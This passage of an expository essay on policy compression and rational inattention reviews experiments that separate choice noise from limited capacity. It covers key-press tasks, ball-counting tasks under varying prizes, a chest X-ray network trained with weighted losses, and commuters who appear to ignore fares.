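| Right size and destination | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Right size | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Right destination | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| None (reward of zero everywhere) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from the last row, each sorter reaches the frontier for exactly one goal. We can't simply pick the goal with the smallest gap, because a reward of zero everywhere, as in the last row, has a flat frontier that every policy is on. Dividing all the rewards by ten would also divide every gap by ten. We can correct for scale by dividing the gap by the difference between the best score with no information and the best score with unlimited information. For a reward of zero everywhere, that difference is zero, so the fraction is undefined and we need another way to judge indifference.

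One way to test a possible goal is to calculate how many bits the agent could have saved without earning less under that goal. A perfect sorter uses 2 bits. It would need only 1 bit if it cared only about size, and none if it cared about nothing. Provided that the agent doesn't use information it doesn't need, the extra bits are evidence against these narrower goals. This test helps least with agents whose policy complexity is already near zero, because they have almost no bits to save.

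Comparing whole policies is also better than comparing points on a plot, since different policies can share a point. For each candidate goal, the best policy at a given β assigns a probability to every choice the agent made, so a researcher can find which goal, with its best-fitting β, predicts those choices most accurately. This would distinguish the sorter whose goal concerns size from the one whose goal concerns destination.

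A researcher who invents a candidate reward function for each policy she observes will always find one that fits. Sims (2015), in *The cost of misremembering*, avoided this by taking a candidate from earlier research. From people's errors in a visual memory task, he estimated how large a penalty each type of error would have to carry for a memory of limited capacity to make those errors. He then compared the results with the behavior of a memory that would be best for correcting one's gaze after the eyes have landed in the wrong place. Because researchers had already identified this natural task, he didn't have to tailor the goal to his data. His estimate still depends on assuming that the memory uses its capacity efficiently.

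### What a gap can mean

An agent that falls well short of the frontier for its designer's intended reward may have a different goal, like the sorter that cares only about size. Noise, incomplete learning and other kinds of cost can also produce such a gap.

When all kinds of parcel are equally common, the noisy sorter is exactly on the frontier. When 70 percent of parcels are of one kind, it still sorts 81 percent correctly, but its policy complexity is now 0.63 bits, and a sorter on the frontier at that complexity would get about 88 percent right. The noisy sorter falls about 7 percentage points short because it spreads its errors evenly over common and rare parcels.

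Incomplete learning can produce the same gap. Suppose a sorter that is penalized for using information learned its policy when all four kinds of parcel were equally common, and has not yet adjusted to the new mix. It would make the same choices as the noisy sorter, but its gap should close with more experience. Mistaken learning can lose much more reward. A sorter that has learned to put each kind of parcel in a different wrong bin uses 2 bits and earns nothing.

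The form of the information cost can push an agent below the frontier only if the cost depends on something other than mutual information. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) fitted several cost functions to four experiments with people. A cost that grows with the square of policy complexity fitted best, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. With such a cost, each extra bit adds more to the cost than the last, which affects where on the frontier an agent stops. It doesn't push the agent below the frontier, because all policies of the same complexity have the same cost, so the agent still does best by earning as much reward as it can at that complexity.

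A cost that depends on anything other than mutual information can push the agent below the frontier. *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework* (Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues, 2026) argues for adding a separate cost for uncertainty that an agent can't remove. An agent with both costs may have good reason to give up some reward that would be attainable if mutual information were the only cost. Some information may also be harder to get than the rest. Suppose every parcel has its size printed in large letters and its destination scribbled in pencil. A sorter that wants to get both right but can't read the pencil will use its 1 bit on size and earn 0.50 points, just like the sorter that doesn't care where the parcels go.

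## Which experiments separate noise from limited capacity?

If people care only about the money an experimenter pays them for correct answers, she knows their reward function and can study their mistakes. Limited capacity should make people favor the actions they take most often overall, because of the factor p(a), while a Boltzmann agent takes two equally bad actions equally often.

In the 60/40 example, this lean appeared as lower accuracy in the rare state. With three states, it also affects the choice between the two wrong answers. Suppose picture A appears 60 percent of the time and pictures B and C 20 percent each, and each picture has its own correct key, worth 1 point. If exp(β) = 18, a Boltzmann agent and an agent with an information penalty are both right 90 percent of the time overall. When picture B appears, the Boltzmann agent presses A's key 5 percent of the time and C's key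 5 percent. The other agent presses A's key 16 percent of the time and C's key only 4 percent. Both keys earn 0 points when B appears, so a difference in value can't explain its preference for A's key.

### Three tasks with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman designed three tasks around this difference and registered their analyses in advance. On each trial, their 200 online participants saw one of three pictures, pressed one of three keys and immediately learned whether they had earned a point. More points meant more pay. Each task compared a control condition with a condition that should change how people compress their policies. The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

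| Task | Change from the control condition | Policy complexity | Average reward | Lean toward the common key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One picture appears on 60% of trials | No clear change | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 on the two rare pictures |
| Shared key | One key is correct for all three pictures | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 on the two pictures with a second correct key |
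| Deadline | One second to respond instead of two | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | Stronger than in the control condition (0.32) |

In the frequency task, the control condition showed every picture 30 times. The other condition showed one picture 90 times and the other two 30 times each. On the rare pictures, people pressed the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, though both had the same chance of a reward. They had no such preference in the control condition, or between the two wrong keys for the common picture, which both belonged to rare pictures. The theory predicts all three results. The effect was small, but 30 presentations leave few mistakes to count, so the effect size (d) could be small even if everyone had a slight preference.

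People also earned more in this condition than in the control condition, with equally complex policies, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence, because they had three times as much practice with the common picture.

In the shared-key task, two of the pictures had a second key that was just as reliable as the shared one. A Boltzmann agent would use both equally, but people preferred the shared key. Their policies were also simpler and earned more reward than in the control condition. Lai and Gershman note that their noisy models predict much the same for these two measures, so only the preference is evidence against noise. The preference can't show that limited capacity reduced anyone's reward, because using the shared key didn't reduce people's reward and even a tiny penalty on information would make them prefer it.

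In the deadline task, two pictures shared a correct key and the third had its own. When people had less time, they pressed the shared key more often on the third picture, where it was wrong. On the other two pictures, the second-best key was an uncommon one, and people did not press it more often. If hurrying had simply lowered β, both kinds of mistake should have increased.

People with simpler policies leaned more. The correlation was weak in the frequency task (−0.18) and strong in the shared-key task (−0.82). Some relationship is almost inevitable because both measures come from the same choices. Not all of it is inevitable, though, since someone who pressed keys at random would have a simple policy and no lean. Lai and Gershman also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with 40 people that varied the number of pictures. The lean appeared at every number of pictures and grew slightly, though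 not steadily, as the number increased.

Lai and Gershman fitted eight models to their own data. Five were compression models, which penalize policy complexity, two were Boltzmann learners, and one combined gradual learning with a limited working memory. The compression models fitted better than the other three, but their scores were close. In the best-scoring model, people aim for a certain average reward. Lai and Gershman preferred another, in which people take account of both a capacity and such an aim, because its simulations came closest to how people's behavior changed during learning. When they fitted all eight models to data simulated from their preferred one, they could tell that a compression model had produced the data but not which one.

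Even the gap between compression and noise in these scores is hard to interpret. Each model was fitted to response times as well as choices, and the three rival models used a different theory of response times. A rival could therefore fit badly because of its timing assumptions. The pattern of mistakes doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to rely on it more than on the scores.

### A safe key

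In a task with more actions, noise and limited capacity can lead to very different predictions. Liu and Gershman showed people six pictures and gave them seven keys. Each picture had its own correct key, and people earned 1 point for pressing it. They lost 0.18 points if they pressed the key for a different picture. The seventh key was a safety key, which earned them 0.2 points whatever the picture. Liu and Gershman told people the correct keys before the first test and gave them 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds to respond, depending on the block. People lost a point if they missed the deadline. The analysis included data from 75 people.

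An agent that can't use any information about the picture should always press the safety key, because a blind guess among the other six earns less than 0.02 points on average. As a Boltzmann agent gets noisier, it spreads its presses over all seven keys instead. With these rewards, it presses the safety key at most about 15 percent of the time, whatever its β.

People used the safety key more when they had less time. In Liu and Gershman's fitted model, a longer deadline reduced its use by about 31 percentage points. Hurried participants must therefore have used it at least about 31% of the time, which is about twice as often as a Boltzmann agent could. This is strong evidence against pure choice noise if people knew what the keys were worth.

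### Response times

Another way to look for a limit on information is to measure how long people take to respond. If the brain stores a policy as a code and reads it at a constant number of bits per second, response time should increase linearly with policy complexity. People should also take longer to choose an action that is much more likely in the current state than it is overall.

In Lai and Gershman's tasks, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. Their noisy models predicted the opposite, because the possible actions in these models race each other and an action that dominates the policy tends to win quickly. Liu and Gershman found that response time rose by about 0.27 seconds for each extra bit of policy complexity. They also found that the number of different keys a person used, which psychologists have long linked to response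 time, explained little more once they accounted for complexity.

Wu and Sims apply the same idea to their grid worlds. Their simulated agents are slowest near the hazards, where they depart most from their usual actions. The simulation can't confirm the theory, because Wu and Sims defined response time as a fixed delay plus a term that grows with that departure. It does suggest testing whether people also slow down near hazards, since in a race model a person who knows that only one step is safe should choose it quickly.

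A positive correlation between policy complexity and response time doesn't rule out every kind of noise. An agent that takes longer can often average over more evidence, which makes its choices less noisy. So a careful person would be slow and accurate, with a complex policy, even if their capacity were unlimited. Response times also depend on practice. Lai and Gershman had to add a separate term for how uncertain the choice was, because people kept getting faster even in conditions where their policies were becoming more complex.

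Liu and colleagues varied the value of people's time. In one experiment, 97 people worked in three-minute blocks with a pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds after each choice. Without a pause, quick decisions from a simple policy earn more per minute. With a long pause, a few extra tenths of a second per choice matter less, so a more complex policy earns more. People did use more complex policies when the pauses were longer. We wouldn't expect a Boltzmann agent with a fixed β to respond to the length of the pause.

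People's policies were still simpler than those that would have earned the most per minute, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to mental cost. Their calculation assumes that people always use the best policy at whatever complexity they choose. But noise also lowers policy complexity, so some of the estimated cost may reflect noise. In another of their experiments, policy complexity increased when the number of pictures went from six to seven. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling because it suggests that people had spare capacity with six pictures, although the number of keys also increased.

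### Missing information or a noisy choice?

The tendency to favor common actions is evidence against a Boltzmann policy, but noise in perception or memory could also produce it. Someone who can't quite remember which picture she just saw, but knows which one is most common, will sensibly guess the key for that picture. Her senses may give her a fixed amount of information that she can't redirect to where it is most useful.

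In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed participants a screen of red and blue balls and had them choose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. Participants knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so they could have counted the balls every time, but they generally didn't.

One useful test is whether people make the best use of the information they have. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) uses a condition called "no improving action switches", which comes from earlier work by Caplin and Martin. For each action a person takes, we look at all the occasions on which she took it and check whether some other action would have done better on average. If so, she could have gained by switching without learning anything new, so a lack of information doesn't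 fully explain her choices.

A noisy agent can fail this test. Suppose a Boltzmann agent has to match one of two states, state 1 occurs 90 percent of the time, and the agent is right 75 percent of the time in each state. It takes action 2 in 30 percent of cases, and in three quarters of those the state is actually 1, so it would earn more by always taking action 1. Dean and Neligh varied the probability of each of two states in an experiment, and people largely passed the test, both on average and individually. An agent with mild noise can still pass, and if both states are equally common, a Boltzmann agent passes at any β above zero.

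Someone with poor but fixed eyesight would pass this test too. To find out whether people choose what to learn, an experimenter can add an option. If information takes effort to get, as in the earlier example of the gamble, the addition can violate *regularity* (Dean and Neligh call it monotonicity), the rule that a new option can't make any existing option more likely to be chosen.

Fixed noise obeys regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an agent more likely to choose one of the old ones. If an agent evaluates its options noisily, the option that looks best on a given occasion either still looks best after another is added or loses to the new one. If the noise is in perception, the same argument holds for each impression the agent might get. The argument fails only if the new option changes what the agent finds out. *Attentional Complements* gives the example of a traveler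 whose city opens a bus lane. The bus becomes more attractive, but the traveler may also start checking flights instead of traffic, and what she learns can make her more likely to choose some of the other options.

Caplin and Dean added an action that made paying attention more worthwhile, and found that this changed how often people took the existing actions. Building on this line of experiments, Dean and Neligh report strong evidence against regularity, which broadly agrees with costly information. Neither a Boltzmann policy nor fixed noise in perception can explain this result.

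Regularity can also fail for other reasons. Adding a slightly worse copy of a product can make the original more popular, even when people have nothing more to learn about either. To check for this decoy effect, an experimenter can test whether people tell the states apart better after she adds the option. Models of costly information predict that they will, whereas a decoy might raise the share of people choosing an old option equally in every state.

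The limit that Dean and Neligh found also differs from a fixed penalty per bit of information. In another experiment, people chose between two actions whose payoffs were the same in many different states. An agent with a fixed penalty on mutual information should behave identically in states with identical payoffs, but people were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, the journal version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023) therefore favor a penalty that makes some states harder to tell apart than others. Evidence for a penalty on information is not necessarily evidence for the exact formula with p(a), so an experimenter who relies on that formula should use states that are about equally easy to tell apart.

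### Habit, noisy learning and wrong inference

A person who has pressed one key ninety times may press it again out of habit. In Lai and Gershman's frequency task, habit and compression predict much the same behavior, because the most practiced key was also the best blind guess. Among people with simple policies, those who favored common actions more gained more reward from the change of condition, with correlations of 0.32 in the frequency task and 0.79 in the shared-key task. But the reward didn't depend on why they favored those actions, so habit would have led to the same gain. Lai and Gershman accept that motor habits and a tendency to repeat recent actions may have contributed. Most of their participants fell below the frontier, so something other than favoring common actions was reducing their reward.

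Habit may also be the way a brain compresses its policy, in which case the two explanations don't compete. To tell them apart, an experimenter could announce that a different picture is about to become the common one. An agent that favors one key to save information should change its preference as soon as it has understood the announcement, while a habit should fade only as the person presses other keys. Dean and Neligh did part of this in their experiments. They told people the probabilities instead of letting them build up a habit by trial and error, and found little sign that people neglected those probabilities.

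Noise in learning is harder to exclude. Findling and colleagues argued in 2019 that most choices that seem to go against learned values come from random errors in updating those values rather than from randomness in the choice itself. An agent with only this learning noise always takes the action it currently believes is best, so its mistakes on a given picture should come in runs, whereas the mistakes of a Boltzmann agent with fixed values are independent of one another.

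Noisy learning could even produce a bias toward common actions. If a learner mistakenly applies some of the credit for a rewarded press to other pictures, the learner will overvalue the key that earns the most rewards, whichever picture is shown. Lai and Gershman did not test this possibility, because their comparison models learned about each picture separately.

In Liu and Gershman's experiment, a group of 13 people had simple policies but used six or seven different keys. They earned less than they would have by always pressing the safety key, and limited capacity alone would not cause that loss. When Liu and Gershman added random errors to the values in a simulation, they saw similarly large losses at low policy complexity. They consider noisy values a plausible explanation for this group, but leave it to future experiments to separate such noise from limits on policy complexity.

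An agent may also draw the wrong conclusion without any randomness. Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the variability in behavior comes from such faulty inference rather than from noise in the brain. Suppose someone judges Dean and Neligh's screens by looking only at the left half. Her answer depends on how many red balls appear there, so her mistakes will look random to an experimenter who records only the total number of red balls.

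An experimenter can distinguish noise from a consistent faulty rule, such as looking at only half of the screen, by showing the same screens again, mixed in with others so that people don't recognize them. If a person is wrong a quarter of the time because of independent noise, and every screen is equally hard, her two answers to the same screen will agree 62.5 percent of the time. If she always applies the same faulty rule, they will agree every time. Perfect agreement would rule out noise but not limited capacity, because she may be looking at half of the screen to save effort.

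## Does the agent use more information when more is at stake?

An experimenter can also test for limited capacity by raising the rewards. As in the parcel sorter example, an agent with a fixed capacity doesn't become more accurate when correct answers earn more. But an agent that is penalized for each bit of information it uses makes fewer mistakes, and so does a Boltzmann agent with a fixed β.

A rise in accuracy as the reward grows is therefore evidence against a fixed capacity, but it doesn't show whether the agent is noisy or is trading off reward against the amount of information it uses. If there are two equally common states, these two models predict the same accuracy at every reward. Flat accuracy is ambiguous too, because the agent may have a fixed capacity or may not care about the reward.

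### Three conditions on choices

Accuracy is a good enough measure when every correct answer earns the same prize. For other tasks, economists look at a person's choices in several problems with the same states but different rewards. They compare what she earned with what she could have earned by reusing information that her choices show she had.

The condition of no improving action switches, from the previous section, requires the agent to make the best use of her information in each problem taken alone.

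No improving attention cycles, a condition from Caplin and Dean, applies to an agent's choices across several problems. It requires that she could not have raised her total earnings by reassigning the information she used among those problems, for example by swapping it between two of them.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter condition called no improving switches. It requires that the agent could not have earned more in any single problem by using the information she used in another, even if swapping would have lost her more elsewhere than she gained.

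To state these formally, let P_j(s,a) be the share of occasions in problem j on which the state is s and she takes action a, and let R_i(s,b) be the reward for action b in problem i. The most she could earn in problem i with the information from problem j is

V(i,j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_s P_j(s,a) R_i(s,b).

In the formula, each action she took in problem j serves as a clue to the state, and the response in problem i is the best one given that clue. E(i) is what she actually earned in problem i.

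| Condition | Requirement | Choices that meet it are consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| No improving action switches | E(i) = V(i,i) in every problem | Making the best use of some information |
| No improving attention cycles | V(1,1) + V(2,2) + … + V(n,n) ≥ V(1,2) + V(2,3) + … + V(n,1) for every cycle of problems | Some cost of information, if the condition above also holds |
| No improving switches | E(i) ≥ V(i,j) for every pair of problems, including i = j | A fixed capacity |

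The cycle condition works for any cost of information because the costs cancel. Suppose the information she uses in problem j costs K(j). In problem i, she chooses that problem's information over problem j's only if V(i,i) − K(i) is at least V(i,j) − K(j). When we add these inequalities around a cycle, every K appears once on each side, so only the earnings remain.

With a fixed capacity, the agent can use the same ways of learning in every problem, without penalty. She could therefore have learned in problem i the way she did in problem j, so doing that can't have been better than what she chose. Conversely, if no such switch would have helped, her choices are consistent with a fixed capacity. We can suppose that the ways of learning they reveal are the only ones she has, and each is then the best available for its problem.

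"Capacity" here means any fixed set of ways to learn. The set may be defined by a ceiling on policy complexity, or it may have only one member, as with poor eyesight that no effort can improve. Choices that violate the condition rule out every limit of this kind.

### Counting balls for 5 points or for 95

Caplin and colleagues applied their condition to data from one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, which had 52 participants. Each question showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and participants had to say which. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and a wrong one earned nothing. Each person answered 50 questions at each prize. The experimenters then picked one question at random, and each point earned on it gave a 1 percent chance of winning $40. Because the points were chances of winning, 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much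 as 5 under standard theory.

In the table, policy complexity and β are calculated from everyone's choices pooled together.

| Prize for a correct answer | Correct | Policy complexity | β per point that fits this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 0.09 bits | 0.140 |
| 40 points | 71% | 0.13 bits | 0.023 |
| 70 points | 72% | 0.15 bits | 0.014 |
| 95 points | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.012 |

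At the lowest prize, people earned an average of 3.34 points per question. They would have earned 3.56 if they had been as accurate as they were when the prize was 40 points. They were evidently able to learn that much, so a fixed capacity can't explain why they didn't. Across all four prizes, Caplin and colleagues rejected fixed capacity with a p-value below 0.01, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such large differences.

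The data satisfy the cycle condition, because swapping the information between the two problems would gain about 0.2 points at the 5-point prize but lose about 1.7 at the 40-point prize. With two equally common states and one prize per problem, accuracy must be the same at every prize if capacity is fixed, whereas if information is costly, accuracy only has to never fall as the prize rises.

This test could miss one kind of fixed limit. A person may have a limited amount of concentration for the whole session and save it for the valuable questions. Within the session, she would behave just like someone who weighs the effort of using more information against the prize. To detect this limit, an experimenter could raise all the prizes together for a separate group of people.

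### Constant noise fails too

At the 5-point prize, people were right about twice as often as they were wrong. For a Boltzmann agent, the odds of a correct answer are exp(β × prize), so multiplying the prize by 19 raises the odds to the 19th power. Odds of 2 to 1 at 5 points become about 500,000 to 1 at 95 points. Such an agent would almost never be wrong at the highest prize, but people were wrong a quarter of the time.

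A model with a constant information price, which economists call a Shannon cost, makes the same prediction, so it fails as well. Dean and Neligh concluded that people adjust their attention in response to incentives, but less than a Shannon cost implies. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, an earlier working paper, reports the same result.

Pooled data could exaggerate how weakly people respond to the prize. If half of the participants guessed at random and the other half were nearly always right, pooled accuracy would stay near 75 percent at every prize, even if each person's β were constant. But Dean and Neligh also found the weak response in individuals. Of their participants, 81 percent did not significantly violate either the action-switch or the cycle condition, although both are easy to satisfy with only two states and two actions. The costs that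 explained their choices varied widely between participants.

To explain the weak response, Dean and Neligh considered penalties that rise faster than the amount of information, such as mutual information raised to a power. In the pooled figures, policy complexity roughly doubles between the lowest and highest prizes, while the penalty for an extra bit would have to rise about twelvefold. If the total penalty grew with the square of policy complexity, as in the best-fitting model of Liu and colleagues, the penalty for an extra bit would only about double. To match the pooled figures, the total penalty would have to grow with roughly the fourth power.

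### People may also like being right

These calculations assume that participants cared only about the points. If being right was itself worth about 145 points to them, the total value of a correct answer would rise only from 150 to 240 points. A Boltzmann agent with a constant β of 0.0047 would then be right 67, 70, 73 and 75 percent of the time. These figures are within about a percentage point of the real results at every prize.

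A value of 145 points seems implausibly large, since it corresponds to $58. But only one randomly chosen question counted. If the experimenters drew it from these 200 questions, the satisfaction of being right would have to be worth only about 29 cents per question. We can't rule that out from these choices, so the case against constant noise and a constant information price depends on knowing what people valued. (Dean and Neligh's finding that some states are harder to tell apart than others is separate evidence against a Shannon cost.)

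The case against a fixed capacity is stronger, because anyone who would rather be right than wrong, for whatever reason, would have gained by being as accurate for 5 points as for 95.

### A task where higher prizes don't help

Caplin and colleagues also tested data from four other tasks. In two of them, from a study by Dewan and Neligh, 81 people counted dots and judged angles for prizes of 1 to 100 points. For these two tasks, the table compares accuracy in the lowest and highest quarters of the prizes. For the other tasks, it compares accuracy at the lowest and highest prize.

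| Task | Correct at low prizes | Correct at high prizes | p-value for fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of the 100 balls red? | 67% | 75% | Below 0.01 |
| Are three or four of the seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 63% | 68% | Below 0.01 |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% | Below 0.01 |
| Is the angle 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees? | 45% | 44% | 0.54 |

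The equations task is a weak test. It had only two prizes, and people were already right more than 80 percent of the time for the lower prize, which left little room for improvement.

The results for angles are more informative. People were wrong more than half the time, so they had plenty of room to improve, but they did no better for a large prize than for a small one. The same people became much more accurate at counting dots when the prize was higher, so they can't have been indifferent to the money. Constant noise in choosing doesn't explain the result either, since a Boltzmann agent would make fewer mistakes as the prize rose.

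A limit on perception is more plausible. A person who is unsure how many dots there are can count them again, but looking at an angle for longer may not help much. In a revised version of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) suggest that people reach the limit of what effort can achieve even when the prize is small. They also say that people might be able to do better but not find the extra effort worthwhile for the prizes experimenters usually offer. Experiments with much larger prizes might show which explanation is right.

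### A neural network that reads X-rays

*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) reports a similar experiment on CheXNeXt, a neural network trained to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how bad its predictions are, so the negative of the loss serves as the reward. The experimenters had to retrain the network each time they changed this reward, because changing the loss has no effect on a network that is already trained.

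The network gives each X-ray a score a between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. Its loss is −w log a if the patient has pneumonia and −(1 − w) log(1 − a) if not, so a higher weight w penalizes a missed case more, relative to a false alarm. Caplin and co-authors used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They trained the network 400 times at each weight and averaged the scores to remove the effects of chance in training. The developers of an earlier version had chosen a weight close to 0.99 because only 1.3 percent of the 112,120 X-rays were labeled as pneumonia.

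They began by checking for improving action switches. If the network's information implies that the probability of pneumonia is q, the score with the lowest expected loss is

a = wq / [wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)].

At a weight of 0.99, an X-ray with a 1 percent chance of pneumonia should therefore get a score of 50 percent. The network's scores followed this formula closely. An observer who read them as probabilities would think that the network greatly overestimated the risk, but its loss function made high scores optimal. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) had already shown how to undo this distortion by solving the formula for q.

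Removing the distortion let the experimenters measure how well information learned under one weight worked under another. The table gives the average loss in hundredths, so lower is better.

| Weight used to measure the loss | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

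If the network's capacity were fixed, the network trained with a given weight would have the lowest loss under that weight. But the network trained with 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row, including those for 0.9 and 0.99. Caplin and colleagues rejected fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001. The differences are very small, however. Even in the bottom row, switching to the information learned with a weight of 0.7 would reduce the loss by only about 0.4 percent.

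The results are consistent with costly learning. Using the information learned with 0.7 at 0.99 would lower the loss by 0.005, while using the information learned with 0.99 at 0.7 would raise it by 0.012. A swap would therefore raise the total loss, as the cycle condition requires. But the support for costly learning is weaker than the evidence against fixed capacity. A swap between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave the total loss almost unchanged, and when the experimenters repeatedly resampled the data, the condition held in only 53 percent of the samples.

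### What learning can cost a network

Caplin and co-authors call the network's costs pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to computing time, electricity or any other real expense. They compare pseudo-costs to implicit regularization, the tendency of some training methods to favor simpler solutions, as if the loss contained an extra penalty for complexity. A pseudo-cost is a similar hidden term, which the experimenters infer from what the network learns under different losses.

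This can explain why the network learned most at the lowest weight. Raising w from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts the weight on X-rays without pneumonia from 0.3 to 0.01. Because these X-rays are far more common, the average weight per X-ray falls from about 0.31 to 0.02. Each missed case of pneumonia matters more, but less is at stake overall, so an agent for which learning takes effort will learn less.

The experiment doesn't establish that anything in the network works like a cost. At a weight of 0.99, training also depends much more heavily on roughly 1,400 X-rays labeled as pneumonia, so accidental features of those images may have had more influence on what the network learned. Averaging over 400 training runs would not remove errors caused by the images themselves.

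*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to build a classifier when some errors are worse than others. Suppose doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer can build this weight into the training loss, or train the network without it and adjust the scores afterward. On the X-rays, adjusting the scores afterward gave a lower weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training. It also did better with a different type of network on CIFAR, a standard collection of images.

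They explain that the loss affects both how the network turns its information into a score and how much it gains by learning more. When the loss weights pneumonia 99 to 1, an X-ray with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia gets a score of 92 percent, and one with a 50 percent chance gets 99 percent. Learning to tell these two X-rays apart hardly changes the score, so training does less to encourage it. An engineer who gives pneumonia more weight may therefore get a network that learns less about it.

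### When the reward is unknown

The X-ray experiment has an advantage over experiments with people because the researchers chose the network's loss themselves and did not have to guess the value of each kind of correct answer. The three conditions can't determine these values, because if the agent's reward were zero everywhere, every V(i,j) would be zero and any choices would satisfy all three.

The revealed-preference tests mentioned earlier work even when the agent's goal is unknown. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers an observer who flies a drone past a radar and records how the radar adapts to the drone's movements. To work out which goals could explain the responses, the observer must assume that the radar always prefers more of whatever it is choosing. Without that assumption, any responses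 would pass the test, because they could have come from a radar that was indifferent to everything.

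## How can one tell an agent that cannot use a feature from one that does not care about it?

In the two-state example, an agent earns 1 point if its action matches the state. Suppose state 1 occurs 75 percent of the time and exp(β) is 1.5. An agent with an information price then takes action 1 every time, which follows from a condition that Matějka and McKay derived. We divide exp(βR) for action 2 by exp(βR) for action 1 in each state and average the result over the states. The agent never takes action 2 if this average is at most 1, and here it is 0.75 × (1/1.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.875.

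An agent that doesn't care about the state can behave exactly like one that cannot use it. It may prefer action 1 for its own sake, or it may be indifferent and take action 1 out of habit. Policy complexity is zero in every case, so a longer record of the same behavior won't help tell these agents apart.

An experimenter can learn more by changing the task, because an agent with no interest in the state will ignore it whatever the reward or the frequency of state 1. The agent with an information penalty ignores the state as long as state 1 has a frequency of at least exp(βR)/(1 + exp(βR)), where R is the reward for a match. This threshold is 60 percent here, so the agent starts to use the state if the frequency falls below that. At the original frequency of 75 percent, it also starts if the reward rises above about 2.7 points, which brings exp(βR) above 3.

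A third kind of agent wants to match the state but can't perceive it at all. Neither of these changes affects what this agent does, because action 1 is still its best guess. But if state 2 becomes the more common state, the agent should switch to action 2 once it finds out.

| Change to the task | Agent with an information price | Agent that wants to match but can't perceive the state | Agent with no interest in the state |
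|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always action 1 | Always action 1 | Always action 1 |
| State 1 occurs 55% of the time | Action 1 in 82% of cases in state 1 and 67% in state 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 1 |
| A match earns 4 points | Action 1 in 97% of cases in state 1 and 58% in state 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 1 |
| State 2 occurs 75% of the time | Always action 2 | Always action 2 | Always action 1 |

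If an agent doesn't respond to a higher reward, the increase may have been too small. If it does respond, we learn that it cares about the state, but not how much. Because behavior depends only on βR, it is hard to tell an agent that cares a lot about the state but has difficulty using information from one that cares little but uses information easily.

### Travelers who seem to ignore the fare

Economists encountered this problem in surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical journeys. Some people seem to ignore an attribute of the journeys, such as the fare or the crowding. To estimate how many do, economists usually fit a Boltzmann model in which each person's weight on an attribute is either zero or a single value estimated from the data. They then treat the share of people with a weight of zero as the share who ignore the attribute. One earlier study of this kind implied that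 90 percent of people ignored cost.

Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that this method confuses ignoring an attribute with caring little about it. Someone who gives the fare a small weight doesn't fit the group with a large weight, so the model may put them in the group with zero weight. In a survey of 368 rail and bus commuters in the UK, the usual model implied that 44 percent ignored the fare. When Hess and colleagues let the model estimate both weights, the smaller was about a fourteenth of the larger but clearly different from zero.

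They then kept the group with a weight of zero and let everyone else's weights vary continuously. The table compares this model with the usual one for some attributes in this survey and a second survey, of 996 rail commuters.

| Survey and attribute | Share ignoring it, usual model | Share ignoring it, model with varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| First survey: fare | 44% | 0% |
| First survey: crowding | 79% | 0% |
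| First survey: average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| Second survey: fare | 39% | 16% |
| Second survey: travel time | 42% | 11% |
| Second survey: free wifi | 94% | 80% |

Hess and colleagues find it realistic that many commuters ignore wifi, but they still consider 16 percent too high for the share who ignore the fare. A person who gave the fare no weight would pay any amount for a slightly faster train.

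The model with varying weights is better at separating a zero weight from a small one, but it doesn't show why a weight is zero. Someone who never read the line about wifi and someone who never uses wifi would give the same answers. To tell them apart, we could make that line harder to miss.

### A tax on the price tag

In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft did this with sales tax. American shops usually show prices without the tax and add it at the register. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers gave about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket a second tag showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. The tags didn't change what anyone had to pay, so they should have had no effect on shoppers who already took the tax into account or who didn't care about the extra money.

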